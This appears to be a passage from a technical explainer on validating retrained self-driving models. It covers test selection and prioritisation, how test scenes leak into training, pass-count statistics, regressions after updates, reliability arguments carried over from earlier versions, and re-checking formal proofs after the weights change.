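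The values can also be too broad, or mean less than their names suggest. Goyal and colleagues give 16:00 to 22:00 as a possible range for "dusk", so a test in bright afternoon sun could count as dusk. Their "night rain" affected only what the cameras saw, because CARLA's weather settings don't change how vehicles move. Stopping in time in that setting therefore doesn't show that a car could do so on a wet road.

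One run is enough to mark a combination as covered, but that run may not be typical. In one VIVAS scenario, a car cut in from the right, and Interfuser hit it in rain at night but not in the other three kinds of weather. If the team had tested only at noon, they would have recorded the scenario as covered and passed. Even in the same weather, a single pass may be luck, so each combination needs repeated runs.

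## Choosing which tests to run and which to withhold

Running all 324 school-bus combinations several times, with both the old and the new weights, would take too long for most teams, so they have to leave some out. Which scenarios they should keep depends on their purpose. To find new failures, they need scenarios that the car is likely to fail. To choose data for retraining, they need scenes that the model has seen too rarely. To estimate how well the retrained car drives, they need a fair sample of driving in the operational design domain, most of which the car will probably pass.

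A test set chosen to find failures makes the car look worse than it is. Suppose a team samples 10,000 scenarios at random from its fleet's driving and flags 1,000 as hard. The car would fail 200 of the hard scenarios and 180 of the others, or 3.8% of all 10,000. If the team runs 500 hard scenarios and 450 others, picked at random within each group, it can expect about 100 failures among the hard ones and 9 among the others, a failure rate of about 11.5%.

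The team can correct this by dividing each result by the probability that it would select that scenario:

estimated failure rate = (1/N) × Σ y_i / π_i

N is the number of scenarios on the full list, π_i is the probability of selecting scenario i, and y_i is 1 if the car failed it and 0 if it passed. The sum covers the scenarios the team ran. The team selected hard scenarios with probability 1/2 and the others with probability 1/20, so each failure counts as 2 in a hard scenario and as 20 in any other. The estimated failure rate is (100 × 2 + 9 × 20) / 10,000 = 3.8%, which is correct.

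The large weights make the estimate sensitive to chance. If the 450 ordinary scenarios produce five failures instead of nine, the estimate drops to 3.0%. The correction also requires every scenario to have a known chance of selection above zero. If the team runs only the 500 scenarios it considers hardest, it learns nothing about the rest, and weighting cannot correct for that.

Scenarios used for retraining have the opposite bias. The new model will usually drive better in them than elsewhere, and weighting cannot correct this because training on them has changed the model.

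### Choosing tests that are likely to fail

Some methods look for inputs that the network is unsure about. Feng, Wan and colleagues (2019), in *DeepGini*, proposed a score for classifiers, which are networks that assign a probability to each possible class:

DeepGini = 1 − Σ p_c²

where p_c is the probability of class c. The score is the chance that two random draws from these probabilities give different classes. If a network gives "pedestrian" and "van" a probability of 0.5 each, the score is 1 − (0.25 + 0.25) = 0.5, the maximum for two classes. With 0.9 and 0.1 it is 1 − (0.81 + 0.01) = 0.18. The team would check the first image before the second.

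DeepGini doesn't help when the network is confidently wrong. If the network gives the half-hidden pedestrian a 0.98 probability of being part of the van, the score is only 0.04, and the image that matters most is ranked near the bottom. DeepGini also needs class probabilities, which a planner that outputs a path doesn't produce.

Surprise measures how much an input differs from the training data, as the network processes it. One version, distance-based surprise adequacy, compares the neurons' outputs for the new image with their outputs for the training images:

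surprise = d_same / d_other

Here d_same is the distance from the new image to the nearest training image of the class the network predicts, and d_other is the distance from that training image to the nearest one of any other class. A high ratio of d_same to d_other means the new image is unlike the training images of the predicted class. Testers could use the ratio to flag the pedestrian even when the network classifies her as part of the van with high confidence.

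Both methods may select a hundred near-copies of the same scene. Diversity methods avoid this by choosing each new test to differ from those already chosen. After a van test at 40 km/h and 18 metres, for example, a test at 25 km/h and 35 metres would come before one at 41 km/h and 18 metres. Some researchers have used neuron coverage for this, picking whichever test activates the most new neurons. In one of Feng and colleagues' experiments, 22 of 10,000 images achieved the same coverage as the whole set, so coverage could not rank the other 9,978.

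A team can also weigh the chance of a failure against the time it takes to test for it. If scenario i fails with estimated probability p_i and takes c_i minutes, running the scenarios with the highest p_i / c_i first should find the most failures per minute. A ten-minute scenario with a 20% chance of failure yields 0.02 expected failures per minute, while a two-minute scenario with a 5% chance yields 0.025, so the short one goes first. Since many failures may share one fault, this works best with a diversity method.

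### How the methods compare

In the largest of these comparisons, *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, Weiss and Tonella (2022) tested DeepGini against 38 other ways to rank tests, using handwritten digits, pictures of clothing, small colour photographs and film reviews. They repeated every experiment with 100 separately trained networks because chance during training can change which method looks best.

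Their measure, the average percentage of faults detected (APFD), is high if the failing tests come early in the ranking. With n tests, of which k fail, at positions o_1 to o_k,

APFD = 1 − (o_1 + … + o_k) / (k·n) + 1 / (2n)

If two of ten tests fail, the APFD is 90% when the failing tests run first and second, and 10% when they run ninth and tenth. A random order scores about 50%.

| Method | Digits | Digits, corrupted | Photographs | Photographs, corrupted | Time to rank the digits |
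|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neuron coverage (threshold 0.75, most new neurons first) | 43.8% | 48.7% | 48.9% | 46.7% | 17 s |
| Distance-based surprise | 92.5% | 69.7% | 61.2% | 57.9% | 1,060 s |
| DeepGini | 98.2% | 87.8% | 70.9% | 68.9% | 1 s |
| One minus the highest class probability | 98.2% | 88.1% | 70.8% | 68.8% | 1 s |

The "corrupted" sets add images with realistic faults such as noise and blur. DeepGini did well, but so did a simpler score, one minus the highest class probability. Most versions of neuron coverage were no better than a random order, although one reached 70.4% on the corrupted digits, about as good as surprise.

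DeepGini's advantage was smaller than the original experiments had suggested. Feng and colleagues measured an APFD of 99.1% on a mix of ordinary and adversarial images, but Weiss and Tonella argue that adversarial images favour DeepGini unfairly. DeepGini prioritises images whose class probabilities are close together. Attacks tend to produce such images because they stop changing an image once a wrong class is narrowly the most probable, whereas rain on a camera lens has no such tendency.

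Finding failures and choosing training data can need different methods. On corrupted film reviews, DeepGini was better than surprise at finding misclassified texts (68.9% against 65.2%). But surprise was clearly better for choosing retraining data. A review that the network classifies with low confidence may be ambiguous to people too, in which case retraining on it would help little.

None of these datasets involves driving, and misclassifying an image doesn't always cause a driving failure, since a car that mistakes a pedestrian for a cyclist may still stop.

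### Selecting simulated drives

DeepGini has to run every image through the network before it can rank them. Feng and colleagues consider this negligible because the expensive step in their setting is paying people to label the images. In a closed-loop driving test, the pass criterion usually labels the run automatically, but the simulation takes minutes. A selection method therefore saves little time unless it can predict the outcome before the run, or early enough to stop it.

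*ICST Tool Competition 2025* (2025) describes a competition in test selection for cars that navigate by camera, in which entrants try to reveal as many faults as possible under certain conditions. *An LSTM-based Test Selection Method for Self-Driving Cars* (2025) selects tests using a type of neural network designed for sequences, and *Misbehavior Forecasting for Focused Autonomous Driving Systems Testing* (2025) tries to forecast misbehaviour so that testing can focus on it. *SimFusion* (2026) covers multi-fidelity testing, which combines simulators that differ in detail and computing demands. A team might screen thousands of van scenarios in a simple simulator that draws no camera images, then rerun the most dangerous ones in a detailed simulator. The simple simulator would miss failures caused by dusk or glare.

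These methods are better suited to finding failures than to checking a repair. The competition's description defines test selection as picking only the tests relevant to a particular change. In hand-written code, a tool can often skip tests that never reach the changed lines, but after retraining, no test can safely be skipped. A selector trained on the old model's failures also predicts where that model would fail, whereas a regression is a failure in a scenario the old model passed. Every round of testing should therefore include some scenarios chosen at random, which also provide the fair sample needed for an estimate.

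### The rerun trap

Selecting scenarios because they failed can make a useless repair look like a success. Suppose a car fails each of 1,000 scenarios 10% of the time at random, perhaps because the simulator is flaky. A team runs each scenario once, and the car fails about 100. The team retrains the model on those 100 and runs them again. Even if retraining changed nothing, the car now passes about 90 of them, and the team reports that it repaired 90% of the failures.

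The 100 scenarios failed the first run by chance, not because they were harder than the others, and most of them would pass the second. About 90 of the 900 scenarios that passed the first run would fail the second. A team that reran only those 900 would report about 90 regressions, while rerunning all 1,000 would show about 100 failures, as before.

Real test sets usually mix scenarios the car always fails with scenarios it fails only sometimes. Say that out of 1,000 scenarios, the car always fails 40, fails another 600 on 10% of runs and never fails the remaining 360. The first run produces about 100 failures, 40 of them permanent and about 60 random. When the team reruns those 100 scenarios on an unchanged model, about 54 pass. A repair rate of 54% looks more believable than one of 90%, but here too nothing has been repaired.

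The team can avoid this problem by using the first run only to choose the scenarios, then running both the old and the new model in them several times. With ten new runs per scenario in the original example, the old model fails about 100 of its 1,000 runs. If the new model also fails about 100, retraining achieved nothing. If it fails 20, retraining probably helped. Including the first run in the comparison would raise the old model's failures to about 200 of 1,100, or 18%, so a new model that still failed 10% of the time would look like an improvement.

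Those 2,000 runs take a single machine about a week at five minutes each. More realistic simulators need more computation, and according to *Beyond Infraction Scores*, those based on neural rendering currently need too much for the repeated runs required to map where a model starts to fail. A team may have to do most of its repetitions in a less demanding simulator and save the more realistic one for a small sample.

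A team that logs the car's position and speed for every frame can often rescore old runs after changing its pass criterion, instead of repeating them. *Comfortably Stuck* (2026) aimed to correct how a driving benchmark measures comfort, but no published release included such logs, so it had to run eight models through all 220 routes.

### How test scenes leak into training

Repeated runs don't help if the model has already trained on the test scenes. Even a held-out scenario can be almost the same as one in the training set. Suppose engineers generate 1,000 variants of the van incident with different coats and weather, train on a random 800 and test on the other 200. All 1,000 show the same street and the same van, so a perfect score is little evidence of how the model will drive on any other street.

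The retraining experiments in *DeepGini* show how easily this can happen. For one digit-reading network, Feng and colleagues had 10,000 original test images and about 40,000 adversarial ones, made with four attack methods. They drew retraining data from one half of the adversarial images and measured the result on the other half. If each digit has four altered versions and each version is randomly assigned to a half, about seven in eight digits have versions in both. Splitting the original digits before altering them avoids this overlap.

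For driving data, the team should likewise form groups of related scenes first, then assign each whole group to one side:

- **By failure family.** All variants with the same mechanism stay together, even if their outcomes differ. Held-out families show how retraining affected failures that the team did not train on. To check the repaired family itself, the team has to divide it by something the model could have memorised, for example by training on vans and holding out hedges and parked buses.
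- **By place.** All recordings of a street, or of a whole town, stay together, because a model can exploit a familiar street, as Löwens and colleagues' planner did.
- **By time.** The team trains on recordings up to a certain date and tests on later ones. Nobody can have trained on an event that hadn't happened yet, and later recordings also include new roadworks and a change of season. But a fleet drives the same streets every week, so a split by time alone leaves familiar places in the test set.

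Combining all of these splits leaves less data on each side, and for a rare failure there may not be enough. A developer with only one real van incident has to generate the rest of the test family, and the generated scenes will share the generator's errors.

Leakage can also happen when the training and test data share no scenes, if a team keeps adjusting its model to the same test set. Suppose the team trains 20 versions of the model, each of which would really pass 80% of similar scenarios, and tests them all on the same 200. By chance alone, the results will typically vary by about three percentage points either way, and the best of the 20 will score about 85%. If the team releases that version and reports its score, about five points of it will be due to luck.

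A developer needs a development set of scenarios for comparing versions and a separate held-out set for testing the one it finally chooses. If that version fails and the engineers study the failures in order to retrain again, they have to move those scenarios to the development set and find new ones to hold out. A developer that retrains every few weeks therefore needs a steady supply of new scenarios.

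### What Bench2Drive keeps apart

Bench2Drive is a public benchmark for closed-loop driving in CARLA. Its 220 evaluation routes cover 44 kinds of scenario, 23 weather conditions and 12 towns (*BLUE*, 2026). Each route contains one dangerous situation, such as a pedestrian crossing or a car cutting in. The training routes are separate. In 2026 its developers released version 0.0.4, which has 220 different evaluation routes with new instances of the scenarios (Huang, Chua and colleagues, *AgentMoT*, 2026).

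Bench2Drive separates training from testing by route, which is weaker than separating them by place. *Collision-Aware Vision-Language Learning for End-to-End Driving with Multimodal Infraction Datasets* (2026) notes that models see the test towns during training. It compares this to a robotaxi confined to a mapped area and says that the benchmark is not a strict test of driving in unseen towns. This may be the right test for a company that retrains its cars for streets they already serve, but it wouldn't support a claim about how they drive in a new city.

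Researchers don't all use the same training routes. Bench2Drive supplies over 13,000 recorded drives, but *What Matters for Scalable and Robust Learning in End-to-End Driving Planners?* (2026) found many labelling mistakes in them, including unlabelled parked vehicles in most towns. The route files are not public, so outsiders cannot simply record the drives again. Like several other groups, the paper's researchers recorded their own training data on routes from another CARLA benchmark. Two models with Bench2Drive scores may therefore differ in how much their training roads overlap with the test routes.

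Huang and colleagues trained one part of their system on 264 development routes and carefully split 476 recorded drives into training and validation sets by route, so that no route appeared in both. But they used 60 of the version 0.0.3 evaluation routes to measure how much each part of the system contributed, by removing parts and testing what remained. This tempting reuse of a test set is harmless if they had already settled the design, but any routes used to guide the design become part of the development set.

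The complete system also scored higher on the 60 routes than on the full set. Huang and colleagues chose the 60 to cover all 44 kinds of scenario, and the system succeeded on 90% of them, compared with 85.45% of all 220. This difference matters little when comparing two versions of the system, since both drive the same routes, but using only the smaller set would have overestimated how well the system drives.

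A model can score about the same on a subset of tests as on the full set even if the subset isn't representative. For *Judge, Then Drive* (2026), researchers picked by hand the "most representative and challenging" route from each of the 44 categories. Their model succeeded on 72.73% of these routes and 73.33% of the full set, and they concluded that the subset introduces no bias. But with 44 routes, chance can easily shift the result by seven percentage points, so the close match may be a coincidence. The match also comes from one model, and a retrained version might improve on the chosen routes and get worse on the others.

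Testing on version 0.0.4 can show whether researchers have tuned their models to the older routes. A model that does well on version 0.0.3 only because of that tuning should do worse on the new set. Huang and colleagues' system succeeded on 188 of the old routes and 182 of the new ones, a difference small enough to be chance. The check works only if the model has the same weights in both tests. Thinklab-SJTU's *Bench2DriveZoo V0.0.4* offers new versions of several older models, trained on a version 0.0.4 dataset, so a change in their scores could come from the new routes or the new training.

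New routes in the same towns still can't show whether a model depends on familiar objects. The paired routes in *Fail2Drive* test for that. Gerstenecker and colleagues spread them across a large CARLA town to limit overlap with the official validation routes. A developer could build the same kind of pair from the van incident by keeping the street and the pedestrian's path but replacing the van with an object that isn't in the retraining data.

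## How many passes are enough, and what got worse

Suppose the retrained car passes 50 held-out van scenarios in a row. How much this proves depends on how often the old model failed. If the old model failed 2% of the time, it would pass all 50 with probability 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 0.36, so more than a third of repairs that left the failure rate unchanged would still get a perfect result.

A model that fails each independent run with probability p passes n runs in a row with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. If the model failed 2% of runs before retraining, a team needs 149 clean runs in a row to rule out an unchanged failure rate at the usual 5% level, because 149 is the smallest n for which 0.98ⁿ is below 5%.

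The same formula gives an upper limit for the new model's failure rate, even if nobody knows the old one. The team looks for the rate at which n clean runs would happen only 5% of the time:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

For small p, ln(1 − p) is close to −p, which gives p ≈ 3/n. Statisticians call this the rule of three. After 300 clean runs, the 95% upper limit is about 1%. If the true rate were higher than this limit, 300 clean runs in a row would happen less than 5% of the time. This is not the same as a 95% probability that the true rate is below 1%.

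If the car fails once, the 3 in the formula becomes about 4.7, and ruling out a 2% failure rate takes 236 runs. The team has to choose the number of runs in advance. If it plans 149 runs, sees one failure and then extends the series to 236, an unchanged model can pass at either point, which raises its chance of passing from 4.9% to 7.5%.

Even 149 clean runs don't establish the family claim, that the car passes every scenario in the failure family. If the car always fails in a region of the family that each random draw has a 0.5% chance of hitting, 149 draws will all miss that region 47% of the time.

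For the road-rate claim, the rule of three works with distance instead of runs. To support a limit of one failure per 10 million kilometres, the fleet has to drive 30 million kilometres without a failure. If 3,000 cars each drive 300 km a day, that takes about 33 days, and a developer that retrains every few weeks may never drive that far with any single version.

### Why near-copies don't add up

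The formula assumes independent runs. If a simulator is fully repeatable, running the same scenario 149 times gives the same result each time and provides no more evidence than one run.

Near-copies cause a milder version of the problem. Suppose the team runs 300 scenarios on 30 streets, with ten coat colours on each street. If coat colour makes no difference, all ten runs on a street pass or fail together. The team then has only 30 independent results, so the upper limit is about 10% instead of 1%.

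Usually the runs on a street are related but not identical. A rough correction for groups of m runs is

n_effective = n / (1 + (m − 1) × r)

where r is the correlation between two runs in the same group. With r = 0.5, the 300 runs count as about 55, and the upper limit is about 5.5%. More streets would lower it much faster than more coats.

### Comparing two models on the same scenarios

To look for regressions, the team runs the old and new models through the same 10,000 scenarios, sampled from the whole operational design domain. Suppose these are the results:

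| | New model passes | New model fails |
|---|---|---|
| Old model passes | 9,700 | 40 |
| Old model fails | 60 | 200 |

Retraining repaired 60 failures and caused 40 new ones, for a net gain of 20. In the other 9,900 scenarios, both models passed or both failed, so those scenarios give no evidence about which model is better. If neither were better, each of the 100 changed results would be equally likely to be a repair or a regression. By the exact McNemar test, a split of 60 to 40 or more uneven, in either direction, would then occur 5.7% of the time. A common approximation gives 4.6%, so whether the result is significant at the 5% level depends on which version the team uses. The 95% interval for the net gain is about 0 to 40 scenarios.

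Without pairing, the evidence would look even weaker. If the team compared only the totals of 260 and 240 failures, as if they came from separate samples, a difference this large would arise by chance about 36% of the time.

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (2026), which is about AI agents in general, splits the net gain into two parts:

net gain = (2q − 1) × d

The net gain in the share of scenarios passed is (2q − 1)d, where d is the share of scenarios whose result changed and q is the share of those changes that were repairs. In the example, the gain is (2 × 0.6 − 1) × 0.01 = 0.2%, or 20 in 10,000. There is a gain only if q is above one half, and the 95% interval for q starts at 0.497, so it includes the possibility of no gain.

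Some of the 40 regressions may be flaky scenarios. The team can estimate how many by running the old model through the full list again and counting how many of its passes turn into failures. Rerunning only the new model on only those 40 would be misleading, since some would pass by chance.

Whatever remains needs review by a person, because the net figure treats all failures as equal. One way to set priorities is to multiply severity by exposure, meaning how often the fleet meets the situation. The severity scores here are invented:

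| Change | Scenarios | Severity | Encounters per million km, each | Change in risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No longer fails to yield to people behind vans | 60 | 100 | 0.02 | −120 |
| Now brakes hard beside empty vans | 36 | 1 | 1 | +36 |
| Now fails to yield at ordinary crossings | 4 | 100 | 0.5 | +200 |

After retraining, the car passes 20 more scenarios but is more dangerous, because four regressions occur in a common situation. If the team fixes those four, the update is worth having. The total risk depends heavily on the severity scores, and nobody can say exactly how many hard stops are as bad as one injured pedestrian. A developer might therefore reject any regression that could kill someone, whatever the total risk.

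### Why retraining breaks things

One cause is forgetting. When training concentrates on new examples, nothing keeps the weights at values that worked for the old ones. *MindDrive* (2025) trained a vision-language-action model by reinforcement learning in a simulator and got the best results after two passes. With more passes, the success rate fell from 55.09% to 45.12%. The paper attributes this to the model overfitting recent experience and forgetting what it had learned about scenes, which is plausible, though the drop alone does not prove it. *The Blind Spot of Adaptation* (2026) describes a related loss, in which fine-tuning a vision-language model for driving erodes the broad knowledge that was the reason for using it.

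Retraining can also shift a trade-off without erasing anything the network had learned. Suppose the van scenes teach the perception network to report a pedestrian on weaker evidence. It then detects more half-hidden people, but also mistakes more posters and bin bags for people. The planner may also become too cautious, as ReCogDrive did when every scene in its training set included a pedestrian.

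Some regressions come only from chance in training. In *Positive-Congruent Training*, Yan, Xiong and colleagues (2020) compared two image classifiers that differed only in their random starting weights. Both were right on 78.3% of the test images, but they disagreed on 10.4% of them. If the disagreements split evenly, replacing one classifier with the other would introduce new errors on about 5% of the images without changing accuracy. Starting from the old weights doesn't prevent this, since the fine-tuned models they tested also got some images wrong that the old model had got right.

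### Regressions in updated driving models

Li, Mao and colleagues (2026) report the most direct measurements for driving in *ContinualDrive*. They treated two learned planners, PlanTF and Diffusion Planner, as already in service and updated each with recorded drives from the public nuPlan collection. They added the new data in seven successive groups, labelled by type of situation, such as following a car or waiting for a pedestrian. Both planners take lists of objects as input, so the results don't measure perception.

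The researchers then ran the old and updated planners through the same 56 closed-loop scenarios, each 20 seconds long. A planner passed if it caused no collision, stayed on the drivable area in the right direction and made at least a minimum of progress. They compared four ways to update:

- Full fine-tuning changes all the weights.
- Adapters are small added networks. Only these are trained, and the original weights stay fixed.
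- Replay trains the adapters on the new group plus 512 stored examples from each earlier one.
- Gradient projection steers the adapters' training away from changes that would affect earlier groups.

The p-values below follow from the counts by the exact McNemar test.

| Planner and update | Passes lost | Passes gained | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| PlanTF (32 passes before): full fine-tuning | 19 | 4 | 0.003 |
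| PlanTF: adapters | 12 | 4 | 0.08 |
| PlanTF: adapters with replay | 9 | 5 | 0.42 |
| PlanTF: adapters with projection | 9 | 3 | 0.15 |
| Diffusion Planner (48 passes before): full fine-tuning | 14 | 3 | 0.01 |
| Diffusion Planner: adapters | 28 | 2 | < 0.001 |
| Diffusion Planner: adapters with replay | 1 | 2 | 1.0 |
| Diffusion Planner: adapters with projection | 1 | 3 | 0.63 |

After full fine-tuning, PlanTF failed 59% of the scenarios it used to pass. Across all 12 PlanTF runs, which also varied the random seed and the order of the groups, the updates turned 146 passes into failures and 56 failures into passes. None of the 24 runs with the two planners produced a measurable closed-loop improvement over the planner in service.

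These figures are probably not typical of a production repair. The updates did not target a known failure, and the researchers did not average the weights over the course of training, which may have made Diffusion Planner less stable. Most of its losses with plain adapters came from scenes labelled "stationary".

Averages hid much of the damage. After PlanTF had learned a group of scenarios, later updates turned 116 passes in that group into failures and 117 failures into passes, which leaves the average almost unchanged. Some of these changes were due to chance in training, since two PlanTF models, or two Diffusion Planner models, that differed only in their random seed had different results on 4 to 13 of the 56 scenarios. A regression count therefore needs to be reported with the number of differences that a change of seed alone produces.

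The small test set also failed to show losses. On the original 56 scenarios, Diffusion Planner with replay had a closed-loop score of 0.828, slightly above the old version's 0.823. On a larger set of 630 scenarios, it scored 0.820, below the old version's 0.851. The researchers calculated that a test on 56 scenarios can reliably detect only changes of about 0.14 or more, so "no detectable change" on the smaller set did not rule out a sizeable regression.

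### Limiting the damage

The simplest protection is replay, which mixes old data into retraining. It worked well for Diffusion Planner, cutting the lost passes from 28 to 1 with at most 3,072 stored examples, less than 1% of the training data. But replay could protect only what the team had stored. When the damaging "stationary" group came first, there was nothing to replay yet, and the planner got much worse until later updates undid the harm.

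Li and colleagues also kept one group, high-speed driving, out of the updates. With replay, Diffusion Planner's average path error on that group rose from 4.7 to 7.9 metres, an increase that tests on the replayed groups alone would have missed. More than half of it came with the first update, when the switch to weights without averaging may have contributed.

Another option is to penalise changes to weights that mattered for earlier skills, a method called elastic weight consolidation. *Reinforced Refinement with Self-Aware Expansion for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) compared it with other ways to refine a driving model on hard cases. The penalty generally limited forgetting, but it also limits how much the model can learn, and this method left the largest share of hard cases unsolved, about 40%.

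Yan and colleagues penalise newly wrong answers directly. They call each one a negative flip and measure

negative flip rate = (number of negative flips) / N

over N test examples. In the example with 10,000 scenarios, the rate is 40 / 10,000 = 0.4%. Their training method adds a second term to the usual classification loss:

loss = classification loss + λ × Σ (α + β × c_i) × D_i

D_i is the distance between the new and old models' outputs for training example i, and c_i is 1 if the old model was right and 0 if it was wrong. With α = 1 and β = 5, the term penalizes a departure from the old model six times as heavily when the old model was right as when it was wrong. λ sets the weight of the term.

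They tested this on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, by training the same kind of network twice:

| Training of the new model | Error rate | Negative flip rate |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 30.29% | 6.44% |
| Extra weight on examples the old model got right | 29.34% | 5.72% |
| Imitating the old model everywhere (β = 0) | 31.12% | 3.90% |
| Imitating it mainly where it was right (β = 5) | 30.47% | 2.35% |

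The method removed almost two thirds of the regressions but left slightly more errors overall than ordinary training. This difference in errors was larger when the new network had a better design. In that case, ordinary training reduced the error rate to 25.85%, and training with the penalty reduced it to 26.53%. Raising β to 20 led to more regressions than ordinary training.

None of this involved driving. A planner outputs a path, and many different paths can be right, so a team would first have to define when the old model's path was right, probably by running it in closed loop. The α term also pulls the new model towards the old one's mistakes, so the team would want to switch it off for the van scenes.

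A release gate can stop a bad update before it reaches the fleet, whatever the training method. *The State of Modeling, Simulation, and Data Utilization within Industry* (2019) describes how Uber regression-tested every software release by running it through a set of representative scenarios and flagging any that it failed but an earlier version had passed. A gate can only catch failures that its scenarios test for, and a regression that got through led to Waymo's school-bus recall.

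A release check that rejects a retrained model for any new failure will often reject good models. If a good model has an independent 1% chance of failing each of 100 required scenarios because of random variation between runs, the check will reject it 63% of the time. Running each scenario several times and deciding in advance how many failures to allow makes this less likely.

An open-loop gate is worse than a strict one. In *ContinualDrive*, seven of the 12 updated PlanTF models would have passed at least one of two open-loop measures because their planned paths were closer to the recorded ones. All seven scored lower than the old planner in closed-loop tests, three by a statistically detectable margin. Li and colleagues recommend using open-loop tests only to spot a collapse, and closed-loop tests to decide whether to accept an update.

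### Miles driven by the old version

*Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) requires a reliability claim to rest on tests of the same software version. A company that retrains its model after 100 million clean miles would have to start counting again from zero. Discarding all the old miles seems wasteful, since the new model will usually resemble the old one, but counting them all would assume that retraining did no harm.

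Peter Bishop, Bev Littlewood, Andrey Povyakalo, Lorenzo Strigini, Xingyu Zhao and others have worked on a middle course called conservative Bayesian inference. Ordinary Bayesian inference starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to every possible failure rate before any testing, and updates it with the test results. When the tests produce no failures, the answer depends heavily on the prior, and few assessors could defend a complete one. In the conservative version, assessors state only a few beliefs they can defend, and the result is the most pessimistic answer given by any prior that fits those beliefs.

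Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020), in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, applied this to automated cars. Their target was the US human rate in 2013, p = 1.09 × 10⁻⁸ deaths per mile. By the rule of three, a company needs 3/p, or about 275 million miles without a death, to support that claim at 95% confidence. Now suppose the company already believes with probability θ that its cars are a hundred times safer, with a rate of at most ε = p/100. The most pessimistic prior puts probability θ on exactly ε and the rest just above p. After n miles without a death, the confidence that the rate is at most p is

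C = θ(1 − ε)ⁿ / [θ(1 − ε)ⁿ + (1 − θ)(1 − p)ⁿ]

With θ = 90%, C reaches 95% after 69 million miles. With θ = 10%, it takes 476 million, more than the rule of three requires.

For an update, the researchers add one belief: with probability φ, the new version is no worse than the old one. If the old version has driven 69 million miles without a death, the new version still has to drive the following distance without one:

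| Confidence that the new version is no worse (φ) | New miles needed |
|---|---|
| 100% | none |
| 99% | about 19 million |
| 98% | about 35 million |
| 80% | about 170 million |

The 98% row comes from applying their formula. A single percentage point of extra doubt nearly doubles the requirement.

At 80%, the new version needs more miles than the old one did, even though the old miles count in the new version's favour, because the company started with a strong belief about the old version's safety but has only the comparison for the new one. A very long clean record for the old version can even make it harder to show that the new one is safe. The pessimistic explanation is that the old version was exceptionally good and the new one is not, and more old miles cannot rule that out.

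Littlewood, Salako and colleagues (2020) warn in *On Reliability Assessment When a Software-based System Is Replaced* that using everything known about the old system as the prior for the new one is optimistic, even when the assessor is certain that the new system is no worse. The new system could match the old one exactly if the old one is excellent and be only slightly better if it is poor. Clean tests of the new system would then be less informative than that prior implies.

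They also concede that their results can be too pessimistic to be useful. If the assessor is 99% sure that the old system fails at most once in 1,000 demands, and knows nothing more about it, 10,000 runs of the new system without a failure still leave its expected failure probability at 1 in 1,000. The figure drops to about 3 in 100,000 if the assessor also gives the old system a 50% chance of having no faults at all. That belief may be reasonable for a simple shutdown system in a nuclear plant, but it would be hard to defend for a learned driving model.

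Zhao and colleagues also assume that every mile is independent and equally dangerous, which they accept is only an approximation. They suggest that the initial confidence that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers could come from a simple safety subsystem that engineers can verify by conventional means, such as one that stops the car. A company without such a subsystem would need another reason for that confidence.

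The main objection to the confidence φ is that even small changes to a system can shift its behaviour significantly, so knowledge of earlier versions may not be representative, as *Towards more efficient quantitative safety validation of residual risk* (2025) points out. Littlewood and colleagues knew of no case in which anyone had put a number on φ. For ordinary bug fixes they suggest 50% as a cautious value, because programmers improve a program more often than they make it worse. The results in *ContinualDrive* give little reason to assume that retraining also improves a model more often than it makes it worse.

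A paired comparison on a list of simulated scenarios does not directly give φ, which has to be about deaths on real roads. With 60 repairs and 40 regressions, and no prior preference for either model, the probability that the new model is better on such scenarios is about 98%. Yet four regressions at ordinary crossings could make it worse on real roads despite the better count.

Recent work has not settled how many passes a retrained model needs. *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao, 2026) considers a car that moves from winter to summer driving with its software unchanged. Given 90% confidence that summer driving is no worse, 1,000 failure-free winter scenarios replace only about 120 summer ones. The paper leaves software updates to future work.

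A developer can also limit how much it has to claim at once. *Evaluating the Assessment of Software Fault-Freeness* (2014) explains that for aircraft, the evidence at certification only has to justify the first months of service with a small fleet, and failure-free operation in those months then helps to justify a larger fleet. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026) reports that researchers have since adapted this approach for automated cars. After the van repair, the developer could put the new weights in 100 cars and keep the old weights in the rest. Fewer people would then be exposed to any serious regression in the retrained model. However, at 300 km a day each, those 100 cars would need almost three years to cover 30 million kilometres.

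## Proving properties after the weights have changed

However many scenarios a retrained car passes, there are always speeds and distances in between that nobody has tried. Formal verification takes a whole region of inputs, described mathematically, and proves something about every input in it. Cheng and Yan (2020), in *Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks*, write the statement to be proved as

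f(x) ∈ D_out for every x ∈ D_in

where f is the network with its weights, D_in is the region of inputs and D_out is the set of safe outputs. Retraining replaces f with a different function f′, so the old proof is about a network that is no longer in the car.

### A proof for two neurons

The following example adapts a tiny network from Sotoudeh and Thakur (2021), in *Provable Repair of Deep Neural Networks*. Suppose a network decides how hard to brake when a pedestrian is in the car's path. Its input x is the car's speed in units of 20 km/h, from 0 to 2. Its output y runs from −1 (full braking) to 1 (full acceleration). Both neurons use the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers alone and turns negative ones into 0:

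h₁ = ReLU(x)
h₂ = ReLU(x − 1)
y = −h₁ + h₂

The property to prove is that the car never accelerates towards the pedestrian, so y ≤ 0 for every x from 0 to 2.

In a method called bound propagation, a verifier passes the whole range of speeds through the network at once. Here h₁ lies between 0 and 2 and h₂ between 0 and 1, so y lies between −2 and 1. This doesn't prove the property, because the upper bound of 1 combines the smallest h₁ with the largest h₂, which never occur at the same speed. The verifier therefore splits the range at x = 1. In the lower half, h₁ is between 0 and 1 and h₂ is 0, so y is between −1 and 0. In the upper half, h₁ is between 1 and 2 and h₂ is between 0 and 1, so y is between −2 and 0, which completes the proof for every speed in the range.

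Suppose retraining changes one weight, so that h₂ = ReLU(2x − 1). At 10 km/h the car still brakes at half strength. At 20 km/h it no longer brakes, and at 40 km/h it accelerates fully, since y = −2 + 3 = 1. Tests at speeds up to 10 km/h would show no difference. Fine-tuning usually changes each weight much less than this, but it may change millions of weights.

### Reusing the old proof

Cheng and Yan store the range of outputs that the old proof found for each layer. After fine-tuning, they check whether each new layer still maps the stored range of its inputs into the stored range of its outputs. If every layer passes, the property holds for the new network. Each check involves only one layer, so the checks are much easier than a full proof and can run in parallel.

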